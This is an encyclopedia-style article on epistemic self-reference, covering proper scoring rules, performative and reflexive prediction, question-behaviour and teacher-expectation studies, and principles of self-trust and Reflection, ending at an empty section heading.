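# Epistemic self-reference: credences that affect, or are evidence about, what they describe

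## Credences, calibration and the assumption that the world stays fixed

Epistemic self-reference occurs when a person's degree of belief in something helps bring it about, or when her holding that belief is evidence about whether it is true. The subject lies between epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and decision theory, the study of rational choice. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have also worked on versions of it, often without knowing of one another's work. Most theories of rational belief leave out such cases and use as their standard example a person wondering about tomorrow's weather, which will be the same whatever she thinks.

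Suppose a hiker has to jump a gap in a rock path, and her chance of landing safely always equals the chance she gives herself. If she gives herself 20%, she hesitates and has a 20% chance of clearing the gap. If she gives herself 90%, she runs at it hard and has a 90% chance. A friend on the far side can estimate her chance from how confident she looks, and that estimate can be right or wrong. The hiker can't estimate it in the same way, because her chance isn't settled until she has some level of confidence. Whatever number she settles on will then be accurate, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer 90% to 20%. She does have a practical reason to prefer 90%, since it makes her more likely to land safely, but philosophers disagree about whether that kind of reason should count.

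No real jumper fits this example exactly, but the oddness remains in messier cases. To see where it comes from, we first need the ordinary theory.

### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Probabilism is the view that rational credences must obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. She has made a mistake however the die lands, because six is an even number.

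A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The conditional credence in A given E is the credence in "A and E" divided by the credence in E. Someone who gives each face of a die a credence of 1/6 has a conditional credence of 1/2 that it landed on one, given that it landed on one or two (1/6 divided by 1/3). If she then learns that it did land on one or two, and learns nothing else, her new credence that it landed on one should be 1/2 under the usual rule, conditionalization. The rule removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. She would break it if she ended up with 1/3 for one and 2/3 for two, because her credences in those faces were equal before.

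Revising a credence about a die that has already landed doesn't change how it landed, but when the hiker moves her credence from 0.5 to 0.6, she changes the chance she was trying to estimate.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to judge credences is to compare them with frequencies. A person is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things to which she gives a credence of 70% happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of calibration. A credence of 0.2 is actually calibrated if one-fifth of the relevantly similar propositions are true. It is hypothetically calibrated if the proportion would approach one-fifth as more cases of the same sort were added, which helps when there are few real ones. Both versions depend on a decision about which propositions are similar. Tosses of one coin are easy to group, but the hiker's jump could be grouped with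 all her past jumps, with everyone's jumps over gaps of that width, or with jumps that people made in the same state of confidence, and these groups may have quite different success rates. Advocates of calibration as a goal don't claim that one grouping is objectively correct.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little use. A forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one is also calibrated, and far more useful. A score that distinguishes the two has to measure how close each forecast was to what happened.

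The best-known score of this kind is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The teaching notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines the Brier score for a yes-or-no event as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 over the long run, and the perfect one scores 0.

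Now suppose that the true chance of an event is 0.7, and that a forecaster who knows this is wondering whether to state 0.7 or something bolder, such as 0.9. If she states 0.7, then with probability 0.7 the event happens and her penalty is 0.3², or 0.09; with probability 0.3 it fails to happen and her penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. Her expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she states 0.9, she does better when the event happens (0.01) and a good deal worse when it doesn't (0.81):

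0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

So the exaggeration costs her 0.04 on average. The squaring matters here. The same notebook lists a simpler penalty, the plain distance between outcome and forecast, and with that one the exaggeration pays:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain-distance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
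| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under plain distance, a forecaster who thinks an event 70% likely does best by announcing that it is certain. Under the Brier score she does best by stating what she thinks. A little algebra shows that this has nothing to do with the number 0.7. If the chance is p and the forecaster states x, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating, and it is zero only when x equals p. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero when the outcome is certain to a maximum when the chance is even. It does not depend on x.

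Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution the observation really comes from, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. In the example, her expected penalty is about 0.61 if she states 0.7 and 0.76 if she states 0.9. In practice the forecaster doesn't know the true chance, so she has to calculate her expected score with her own credence in place of p. The calculation is otherwise the same, so a strictly proper rule gives her a reason to state her actual credence, whether or not it is accurate.

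### The pure observer

The argument for honesty compares two statements, 0.7 and 0.9, against a single chance of 0.7, so it holds p fixed while x varies. That is reasonable for the hiker's friend, provided he keeps his estimate to himself. It is wrong for the hiker. If she moves from 0.7 to 0.9, her chance also rises to 0.9, so her expected penalty falls to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) rather than rising to 0.25 as in the calculation above.

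In her 2013 paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gave the name "pure observer" to the believer for whom the ordinary theory works. A pure observer's belief neither influences the truth of what she believes nor provides additional evidence about it. The two conditions can fail separately.

The hiker violates the condition on influence. Her case involves causal dependence, in which holding or stating a credence changes the probability of the outcome, either towards the credence or away from it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives an example of each. A forecast of high inflation can be self-fulfilling if it leads people to buy goods before their money loses value, which pushes prices up. A forecast that one candidate is nearly certain to win can be at least partly self-defeating if it persuades her supporters that they can stay at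 home, making the result closer than the forecast implied.

A driver who has been drinking and feels sure that she is fit to drive illustrates the condition on evidence. Alcohol both slows her reactions and makes her confident, so feeling very sure is a mild sign of being unfit. This is evidential dependence. Her confidence doesn't slow her reactions, and her fitness is as fixed as the die on the table, but she can't treat her credence as a neutral reading of her fitness, because the credence is itself a symptom of drinking. Once she notices how sure she is, she has evidence that she may not have taken into account in becoming sure.

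The theory of scoring rules developed around a forecaster who satisfies at least the condition on influence. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up of his 1956 paper. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first problem is to find a payment rule that leads him to reveal his actual probabilities. The weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the second problem is to get him to run the ones the client would want. These experiments improve his knowledge of the weather, but nothing he does or announces affects the weather itself.

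The formal definitions of proper scoring rules also treat the world as fixed. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971), which generalised McCarthy's mathematical description of proper rules, calls a rule proper if choosing the true probability density maximises the expected score. This definition presupposes that a true density exists before the forecaster chooses. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states explicitly that the tradition from Brier and McCarthy onwards assumes predictions don't affect the events predicted. It notes a few exceptions, but these are mostly studies of forecasters who tamper with an event after predicting it, not of predictions that themselves affect the event. If predictions can affect events, no strictly proper rule guarantees honesty.

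The assumption is true, or close enough to true, for weather, dice and the distant past. But people also apply formulas that tacitly rely on it to elections, markets, medical prognoses and their own plans, where it can fail.

### Where the problem came from

William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that faith in a fact can sometimes help create the fact. He had earlier imagined a mountaineer who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if he trusts himself to make it. The hiker example above is a numerical version of this case. James defended such belief, and thought it foolish to demand evidence in advance when only believing could produce that evidence.

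The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that the new statistical methods could not make economic forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and so made the forecast invalid. Morgenstern thought this separated forecasts about society from forecasts about nature. His premise is sound, but it doesn't follow that the forecast must be wrong. A forecast can change the outcome and still match the changed outcome, as the hiker's forecast of herself always does. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered Morgenstern's worry by proving that under fairly mild conditions some public forecast will come true after it is published.

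The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank doesn't hold enough cash to pay them all at once, and it fails. Merton meant a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. Unlike the depositors, the hiker needs no one else to share her opinion before it takes effect, and her opinion need never be false. Philosophers of social science later used the broader term "reflexive prediction" for any prediction that, by being made or believed, affects whether it comes true.

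The same question arose in other fields under other names. Decision theorists met it in examples like one that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, in which a man believes that Death is already waiting in whichever city he will choose. The surer he becomes that he will flee to Aleppo, the more reason he has to stay in Damascus. Epistemologists met it when they began to treat adopting a credence somewhat like an action, judged by how accurate the credence can be expected to be. Greaves's paper is about cases where adopting the credence changes what is true. In machine learning, the dominant formulation assumed, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, a data-generating process "impervious to any model's predictions". Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 and called the resulting field performative prediction.

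These lines of work were connected late, and partly by accident. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld did not know of the work on performative prediction when they published *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), on forecasters who influence what they forecast. After discovering that work, they added a note and found that most of their results had counterparts in it.

### The order of the questions

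The hiker has to answer several questions in order, because each answer affects the next. She first needs to know whether, and how strongly, her confidence affects the jump. If it hardly does, she can think about the jump as her friend does. If her confidence is only a symptom of something else, such as tiredness or good training, she has to work out how to use it as evidence without counting it twice. If it does affect the jump, she can look for a credence that will still be right after she has adopted it. There may be exactly one, or none, as could happen if a touch too much confidence suddenly made her careless. There may also be several, as in the tidy version of her case, and then she needs a reason to choose one and has to ask whether expected accuracy is a good reason. The problem is harder if she is still deciding whether to jump, since her credence is then partly about her own decision.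 After that, other people have to work out how to judge the probabilities she gave, and how to reward her for giving honest ones, when giving them helped decide the result.

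## Finding out whether, and how strongly, the outcome depends on the credence

A credence can affect an outcome by more than one route, and the route determines what could stop the influence. Sometimes holding the credence is enough. A person who is sure she will lie awake tonight may lie awake because she is sure of it, without telling anyone or deciding anything. Other credences have an effect only if someone acts on them, or announces them and other people respond.

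The usual example of an announced forecast comes from the philosopher Roger Buck. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes and criticises his 1963 paper on the subject. In the example, an agricultural economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in the price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and switch land to other uses, so the surplus never arrives. The forecast would have come true if the economist had not announced it.

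A forecast can affect an outcome through an action someone takes because of it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that uses a statistical model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default, even if they never learn what the bank predicted.

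| Channel | Causal graph | What would cut it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence held | credence → state of mind or body → outcome | only a change in the credence |
| Forecast announced | credence → announcement → other people's beliefs → their behaviour → outcome | keeping the forecast private |
| Credence acted on | credence → decision → outcome | fixing the decision beforehand |

To tell the channels apart, one can imagine holding an intermediate step fixed and ask whether the outcome would still change with the credence. Suppose the hiker took the same run-up whatever she believed. If her chance of landing would then be the same at 20% confidence as at 90%, her credence affects the outcome only through the run-up. The bank can do something similar by predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate it might charge. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this could remove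 the distortion caused by the interest rate. It wouldn't remove another distortion they describe, in which customers who know that the bank uses a model change their payment habits to look safer.

Sometimes the forecaster wants the forecast to influence the outcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. If a pupil with a low forecast graduates, that is a success for the school, but it makes the model harder to evaluate.

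### What counts as a reflexive prediction

Philosophers of science tried to define this kind of dependence in the 1960s and 1970s, and disagreed mainly about which causal routes to include. Buck called a prediction reflexive if it met four conditions. First, its truth value would have been different if its publicity had been different. Second, without that publicity, the people involved would not have had the beliefs that made the difference. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

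The last condition excludes cases such as a railway timetable, which comes true partly because crews and passengers rely on it. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), Adolf Grünbaum agreed with Buck that the definition should rest on a contrast between normal and disturbed conditions. But the last condition doesn't help someone who has to settle on a credence, because she has to allow for an influence whether or not anyone expected it.

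Grünbaum and Buck disagreed about the role of belief. In 1956 Grünbaum described a guided missile that a computer predicts will miss. The prediction reaches the missile as a new set of instructions, and the missile turns and hits. He asked how this differed in principle from the wheat forecast. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on a belief. Harel thinks the exchange was futile because the two men were using different definitions, and Buck himself called it "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

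George Romanos dropped both belief and abnormality in 1973, defining a prediction as reflexive if the way someone formulates or disseminates it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found two faults in how Romanos spelled this out. One was that Romanos required only that spreading the prediction be sufficient for the event, which would include a prediction that sets off a run on a bank that was going to fail that day anyway. Kopec therefore added a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, calling a prediction strongly reflexive if disseminating it is sufficient to switch its truth value.

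The other fault is that requiring sufficiency excludes predictions that only change the probability of the outcome. Kopec shows this with an invented election. Among voters who have made up their minds, Smith leads Jones by nine. Ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and this leads 18 people who had not meant to vote to turn out for him. Jones then leads by nine and loses only if all ten coins favour Smith. The broadcast has raised his chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but it was not sufficient for his victory, so the prediction isn't strongly reflexive. Kopec calls a prediction weakly reflexive if disseminating it changes the probability of the predicted event. This definition covers the election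 and allows for degrees of reflexivity.

Harel objects that definitions of this kind are too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a certain kind of journal next year, and the figure would otherwise be one too high. The scholar publishes the prediction in such a journal, and that article makes the total right. Publishing the prediction made it come true, but nobody reacted to it or even had to read it. Harel wants to study how agents respond to what they believe, so he requires that they believe the prediction and that their reaction explains the result.

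He also compares predictions over time, instead of comparing what happened with what would have happened. On his account, a theory is self-defeating if its predictions were true before people believed them and false afterwards because of how people reacted. He claims this is an advantage because scientists can check an earlier prediction, whereas nobody can check what would have happened. But the word "because" in his definition still requires a judgment about what would have happened. Wheat prices can change from one year to the next because of drought or war, so to attribute a change to the growers' reaction, the economist has to judge what the price would have been without it.

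Kopec's probabilistic version is the most useful of these for settling on a credence. It includes the journal article, because the scholar has to take the article into account whether or not anyone reads it. However, the definition covers only flat predictions such as "Jones will win". Kopec notes at the end of the paper that a forecast such as "a 90% chance that X will win" might move the real chance closer to 90% or further from it, and that the definition would need extending to deal with this.

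### The response function

The extension is to ask about every possible forecast at once. For each number x from 0 to 1, the response function f gives the probability f(x) of the outcome if someone holds credence x or announces x as her forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome it produces, and trace the idea to the economists' work of 1954.

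The graph of f, with x on the horizontal axis and f(x) on the vertical axis, shows most of what matters. If the line is flat, the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. If it rises, higher forecasts make the event more likely (self-fulfilling), and if it falls, they make it less likely (self-defeating). The slope measures the strength of the effect. At a slope of 0.25, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance by 2.5 percentage points. In the simplified hiker example, f(x) = x, so the slope is 1.

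Chan proposes two formulas that make this concrete. Let p be the chance of the event when the forecast exerts no pull. In the "drift" formula the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast,

f(x) = αx + (1 − α)p,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the slope. In the "reversion" formula the chance moves towards one half as the forecast becomes more extreme,

f(x) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, with w = 4(x − 0.5)².

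The weight w is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. For a candidate with p = 0.8, and with α set at 0.25, the formulas give these chances of winning:

| Forecast announced | No dependence | Drift | Reversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

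Under drift, a forecaster who exaggerates and says 90% raises the chance only to about 83%, so most of the exaggeration is still an error. The reversion column rises and then falls, so this function has no single slope. At high forecasts, it fits the explanation that her supporters become complacent and stay at home. It fits that explanation badly at low forecasts, because an announced 10% ought to make her opponent's supporters complacent and raise her chance above 80%. A formula that is plausible near the usual forecasts may be wrong elsewhere.

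Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure the strength of the dependence with a single number called sensitivity. For one probability, a sensitivity of ε means that changing the forecast by some amount changes the chance by at most ε times that amount. The sensitivity is 0 in the static case, 0.25 for the drift column, and 1.2 for the reversion column, because the line has that slope at its ends.

The graph doesn't compare making a forecast with making none. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of keeping an appointment if nobody asks her about it, and a 60% chance if somebody asks how likely she is to go, whatever she answers. Asking has a large effect, and Kopec's definition would count it, but f is flat at 0.6. She can treat her answer as an ordinary estimate, provided she remembers that someone has asked. Several experiments cited as evidence of self-fulfilling belief measure only this effect of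 asking.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known of these experiments is Steven Sherman's, from 1980, described in *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016). Sherman asked one group to predict whether they would do something socially desirable and did not ask another group. Later, 31% of the people he had asked reported doing it, compared with 4% of the others. For something undesirable, the figures were 40% of those asked and 68% of the others. Sherman called errors in such predictions self-erasing, because people who make flattering predictions about themselves then partly live up to them.

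Later studies found much smaller effects. The table gives averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for pooling studies that measured different things. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.07 means roughly three more people in every hundred do it, and an effect of 0.24 means roughly ten more. The first row comes from *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015). The second comes from a review that Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared with it in a commentary.

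| Studies pooled | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
| Wood and colleagues: 116 published tests, many kinds of behaviour | 0.24 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues: randomised trials on health behaviour | 0.09 |
| Wilding and colleagues: 94 tests, 116,087 people | 0.14 |
| The same 94 tests, with a correction for unpublished studies | 0.08 |
| Randomised trials among the 94 (22 tests) | 0.07 |
| Tests on voting among the 94 (8 tests) | 0.06 |

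The effect is smaller in studies with better methods. Wilding and colleagues found an effect of 0.33 in laboratories and 0.07 in the wider community. They also found 0.20 in studies with an unclear or high risk of bias, compared with 0.07 in those with a low risk. Rodrigues and colleagues add that researchers often test the effect as a side question within a larger trial, and may not report it if they find no effect. Their review found only one preregistered trial, and that trial found no effect. Two large later trials, on bowel cancer screening and on organ donation, also found none. A fair estimate of the effect is about 0.07, though it varies a good deal between behaviours. Flossing has the largest average, 0.61, but that figure is based on three tests.

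Voting matters most for the theory of self-fulfilling forecasts, but the evidence there is weak. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that, in a small sample, students asked about voting in the next day's election were about 25 percentage points more likely to vote than students who weren't asked. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich published a much larger replication in 2003 and found no such effect. The pooled figure for eight voting tests is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.16, which is compatible with no effect and hard to reconcile with one close to the original.

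It is also unclear how much of the remaining effect depends on credences. If predicting one's behaviour changes it, questions that ask for a prediction should work better than questions about intentions. Wood and colleagues did find this, with average effects of 0.29 for predictions and 0.12 for intentions. In Wilding and colleagues' wider collection, the two were nearly equal (0.25 and 0.23), and questions about behaviour itself, which need not call for any prediction, still had an effect of 0.07. Psychologists have suggested that a question brings attitudes to mind, that it makes people uncomfortable about falling short of their standards, or that imagining an act makes it easier to do. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations. Rodrigues and colleagues want trials that compare a questionnaire with a simple reminder. Until someone runs them, it remains possible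 that the question works only as a reminder.

None of these studies assigned people to give a prediction of 30% or 80% for their own behavior. They therefore provide some evidence about the difference between asking for a prediction and not asking, but almost none about the slope of f.

### Election forecasts and teachers' expectations

Experiments on announced forecasts come closer to measuring the slope, because the experimenter chooses the number. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning. These forecasts made people more certain of the result than projected vote shares did, and many people confused the two. To measure turnout, the researchers used a game in which voting cost money. Participants voted less when the stated probability made the result look settled.

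That is evidence, from a game rather than a real election, that forecasts can keep people at home. It doesn't by itself give the response function f for who wins. If a forecast of 90% discourages equal shares of both sides, turnout falls but the winner stays the same. The forecast affects the result only if it discourages one side more. Westwood and colleagues argued that forecasts hurt the leading candidate more, which would make f fall at the high end, as in Chan's reversion formula, but the game can't tell us how large that effect is in a real election.

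The longest dispute of this kind concerns teachers. A school can express a forecast about a child without stating it. Kopec observes that putting a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers conveys a forecast to anyone who knows what the group is for. In the experiment reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual progress, but they had picked the names at random. Over the school year these pupils gained about four more IQ points than their classmates on average, almost entirely because of large differences in the first two grades. Critics replied that the IQ test was unsuitable for children so young.

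When Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 such experiments in 1984, he found that the effect depended on how well the teachers already knew the children. It was appreciable when teachers had only recently met the children and close to zero when they had taught them for more than about two weeks, presumably because by then they had formed their own opinions. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber, reviewing 35 years of this research in 2005, concluded that self-fulfilling effects in classrooms exist but are typically small, and that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. Rosenthal and Jacobson could separate these explanations because they assigned the expectations at random, whereas ordinary school records show only that high expectations go with high marks.

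### Data that can identify the function

The same difficulty affects any record of past forecasts. Suppose a meteorologist and a stock tipster have identical records: events happened a fifth of the time when they forecast 20% and four-fifths of the time when they forecast 80%. The meteorologist has no influence on the weather, so her response function is flat on any given day, at 0.2 on dry-looking days and 0.8 on wet-looking ones. The tipster's followers buy whatever he recommends, and his function is f(x) = x. Plotting how often the events happened against the forecasts gives the same diagonal line for both.

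The plot shows how often the event happened when the forecaster chose to say x. The response function gives the probability that it would happen if she said x in this case, including for values of x that she would never choose. The two match only if her choice of number was unrelated to the circumstances, but a competent forecaster bases her number on them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, warn that a run of true predictions seems to be a reason to trust a predictor even when nobody can explain the success, an impression that would benefit the tipster.

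Nor can one safely discount a successful prediction by some standard amount for its influence. Kopec shows this with an election in which A, B and C choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, and the analyst predicts on that basis that X will win. If the voters don't hear the prediction, they toss fair coins. X then wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X is three times as likely under the theory. Now suppose they do hear it. In each of the following versions the announcement makes a win for X more likely overall, but its effect on the evidence differs:

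| How the voters respond | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They don't hear the prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X; the others toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A votes first; B and C back X only if A did not, and otherwise toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A votes first; B and C back X if A did, and otherwise toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

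In the third row the ratio is below 1, so X's victory is evidence against the theory that predicted it. Even when we know a forecast was self-fulfilling, we need to know something about how people responded to it to tell whether its success counts for or against the theory behind it, and how much.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to find out how the outcome depends on the credence. The experimenter gives comparable cases forecasts that differ for reasons unconnected with the cases, and compares the outcomes. Testing two values of x gives two points on the line. Detecting a rise followed by a fall, as in the reversion column, takes at least three values. If the experimenter can randomise only whether the forecast is published, the experiment measures the effect of publishing the usual forecast, but not the slope. Where experiments are impossible, a cut-off can sometimes be used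 instead. If a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, the pupils at 59% and 61% are nearly alike apart from the help, so a difference in their results is probably due to it. This comparison works only near the cut-off.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same limit in machine learning. An organisation that has deployed one model can check whether that model still fits the data it has helped to produce. Those data don't generally show how another model would have performed, because people would have reacted to it differently. The alternative is to model the reactions directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that anyone who can simulate the environment's response can test forecasts without releasing them, but that a response model estimated from samples introduces its own errors.

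There may also be no stable response function. The basic theory assumes that people respond to a given forecast in the same way however often they have heard it, but real audiences lose trust in a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong. Harel argues that some reactions are unpredictable in principle because they are creative. For example, suppose an astronomer correctly calculates that, with existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and the announcement drives an engineer to invent a way of deflecting it. Nobody could have specified the response function beforehand, because it depended on an invention that did not yet exist. The possibility of such reactions is a reason to put wide error bars on dramatic and novel forecasts. It matters much less for routine forecasts, to which people have responded many times.

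The hiker can't run a laboratory experiment, and her past jumps are a poor guide because she was probably most confident before the ones she had prepared for best. She needs cases where something changed her confidence without changing her ability or the gap. If a friend had sometimes misread the width of a practice gap to her, she could compare her jumps after he understated it with her jumps over the same gap after he overstated it. A similar test of the driver who has been drinking would probably show that his confidence has no effect on his reactions, which would mean that f is flat. He still can't ignore how sure he feels, because his confidence is a symptom of the drinking.

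## Using one's own credence as evidence

The driver who feels sure that he is fit to drive can estimate his fitness from what he knows about the evening, such as how many drinks he had, and from how sure he feels. Suppose his credence that he is fit would be 0.8 if he ignored the feeling. He also knows that on evenings like this one he feels this sure 60% of the time when he is unfit, but only 30% when he is fit. The feeling is twice as likely if he is unfit, so it halves the odds that he is fit from 4:1 to 2:1, and his credence should fall to about 0.67.

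He shouldn't make this correction if he already has better evidence of the same thing. If he knows his blood alcohol level from a breath test, and the alcohol explains both his confidence and his reactions, his confidence gives him no further evidence about his reactions. Nor should he take his new, lower credence as a sign that he is sober after all. His credence fell because he did the arithmetic, and his initial confidence is still evidence that he is drunk.

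### Trusting one's present credence

Philosophers have asked a more general question, which is what a person should make of the fact that she has a particular credence. A popular answer is the principle of self-trust:

Cr(A given that my credence in A is x) = x.

The principle is more than the tautology that someone whose credence is x has a credence of x, because its left side is a conditional credence and the supposition may be false. A woman who thinks her credence in rain is 0.3 can still ask how likely rain would be if her credence were really 0.6. Under the principle, she should answer 0.6. If she completely trusted a weather forecaster, she would use the same rule with the forecaster's credence in place of her own.

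The principle comes from work on higher-order probability, the theory of probabilities about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* traces some of its history. In 1980, Brian Skyrms found a version useful but showed that it had counterexamples. In 1988, Haim Gaifman built a theory around an "expert function", the probabilities of someone with maximal knowledge, and endorsed a strong form of self-trust in which no further information about oneself matters.

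Bas van Fraassen's better-known Reflection principle, from 1984, is about future credences:

Cr today(A given that my credence in A tomorrow will be x) = x.

Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that this roughly means a person's credence now should equal the credence she expects to have later. If she thinks her credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, it should be 0.7 today. The principle fails when she expects something to damage her judgement. If she is going to take a drug that will convince her she can fly, her future certainty is no reason to believe it now. Similarly, expecting to forget in a year that she had eggs for breakfast today is no reason to doubt it this morning.

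Christensen (2007) argued in *Epistemic Self-Respect* that self-trust is false too, even though it concerns a single time and these counterexamples depend on something going wrong between two times. Van Fraassen thought self-trust uncontroversial. Suppose reputable psychologists tell Christensen that most people in his culture, including those who sincerely deny it, have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. Self-trust implies that, conditional on being one of these people, his credence that he is the Messiah should be 0.0001. Christensen thinks it should be below one in a million, since millions of other people would have the same credence.

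Defenders of self-trust can reply with a short proof. Suppose a person is certain that her credence in A is x, and is right about that. Conditioning on something she is already certain of changes nothing, so her credence in A, conditional on that credence being x, is the same as her credence in A, which is x. Christensen accepts the proof but denies that an ideally rational person would be certain of her own credences, because people can be wrong about what they believe and no evidence could make her certain that she was an exception.

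Another defence uses bets. Suppose that a woman's credence in A is 0.1 on the supposition that her credence in A is 0.5, and that she gives the supposition itself a credence of 0.2. A bookmaker who knows her credences can offer her bets that each look fair to her and still be sure to win. Bet 1 is on whether her credence in A is 0.5. Bet 2 is against A and is called off unless her credence is 0.5. He offers Bet 3, at even odds on A, only if her credence is 0.5. Her gains and losses in pounds are:

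| Case | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence is 0.5, A is true | +0.80 | −9 | +5 | −3.20 |
| Credence is 0.5, A is false | +0.80 | +1 | −5 | −3.20 |
| Credence is not 0.5 | −0.20 | off | not offered | −0.20 |

Christensen answers that the bookmaker is sure to win only because he knows what her credence is and she doesn't. The bets are partly about that credence, so she is like someone betting on a face-down card against an opponent who has looked at it. Her loss shows that she lacks information, not that she is irrational.

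Self-trust holds approximately for people who know their own minds fairly well. In Christensen's example, a man planning a walk suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather. He is 90% confident that his credence in sunshine is 0.8, but on the supposition that it is, he thinks sunshine only 60% likely. To be coherent, his credence in sunshine must be at least 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) and at most 0.64 (if he were certain of sunshine in the remaining 10% of cases), so he is incoherent if it really is 0.8. The Messiah case doesn't involve this incoherence because Christensen is fairly sure that he does not have the credence he distrusts. *Self-Respect Regained* (2011) defends self-trust, or a slightly weaker version of it, by pointing to the oddness of thinking "it's raining but I believe that it isn't". That thought is odd in the same way as the walker's, but it is much less like the Messiah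 case.

Even where self-trust holds, it doesn't help someone find the right credence. The walker would satisfy it at 0.6, and also at 0.8 if he stopped suspecting himself of optimism. Self-trust can also seem to rule out reasonable doubt. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident that a patient has an embolism, and then realises that she has been awake for 36 hours. She should be able to think that, given how tired she is, an embolism is less than 90% likely when she is 90% confident of it. But if she is coherent and knows her credence, she can't think this about her present credence and also keep it.

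### Correcting a credence by its track record

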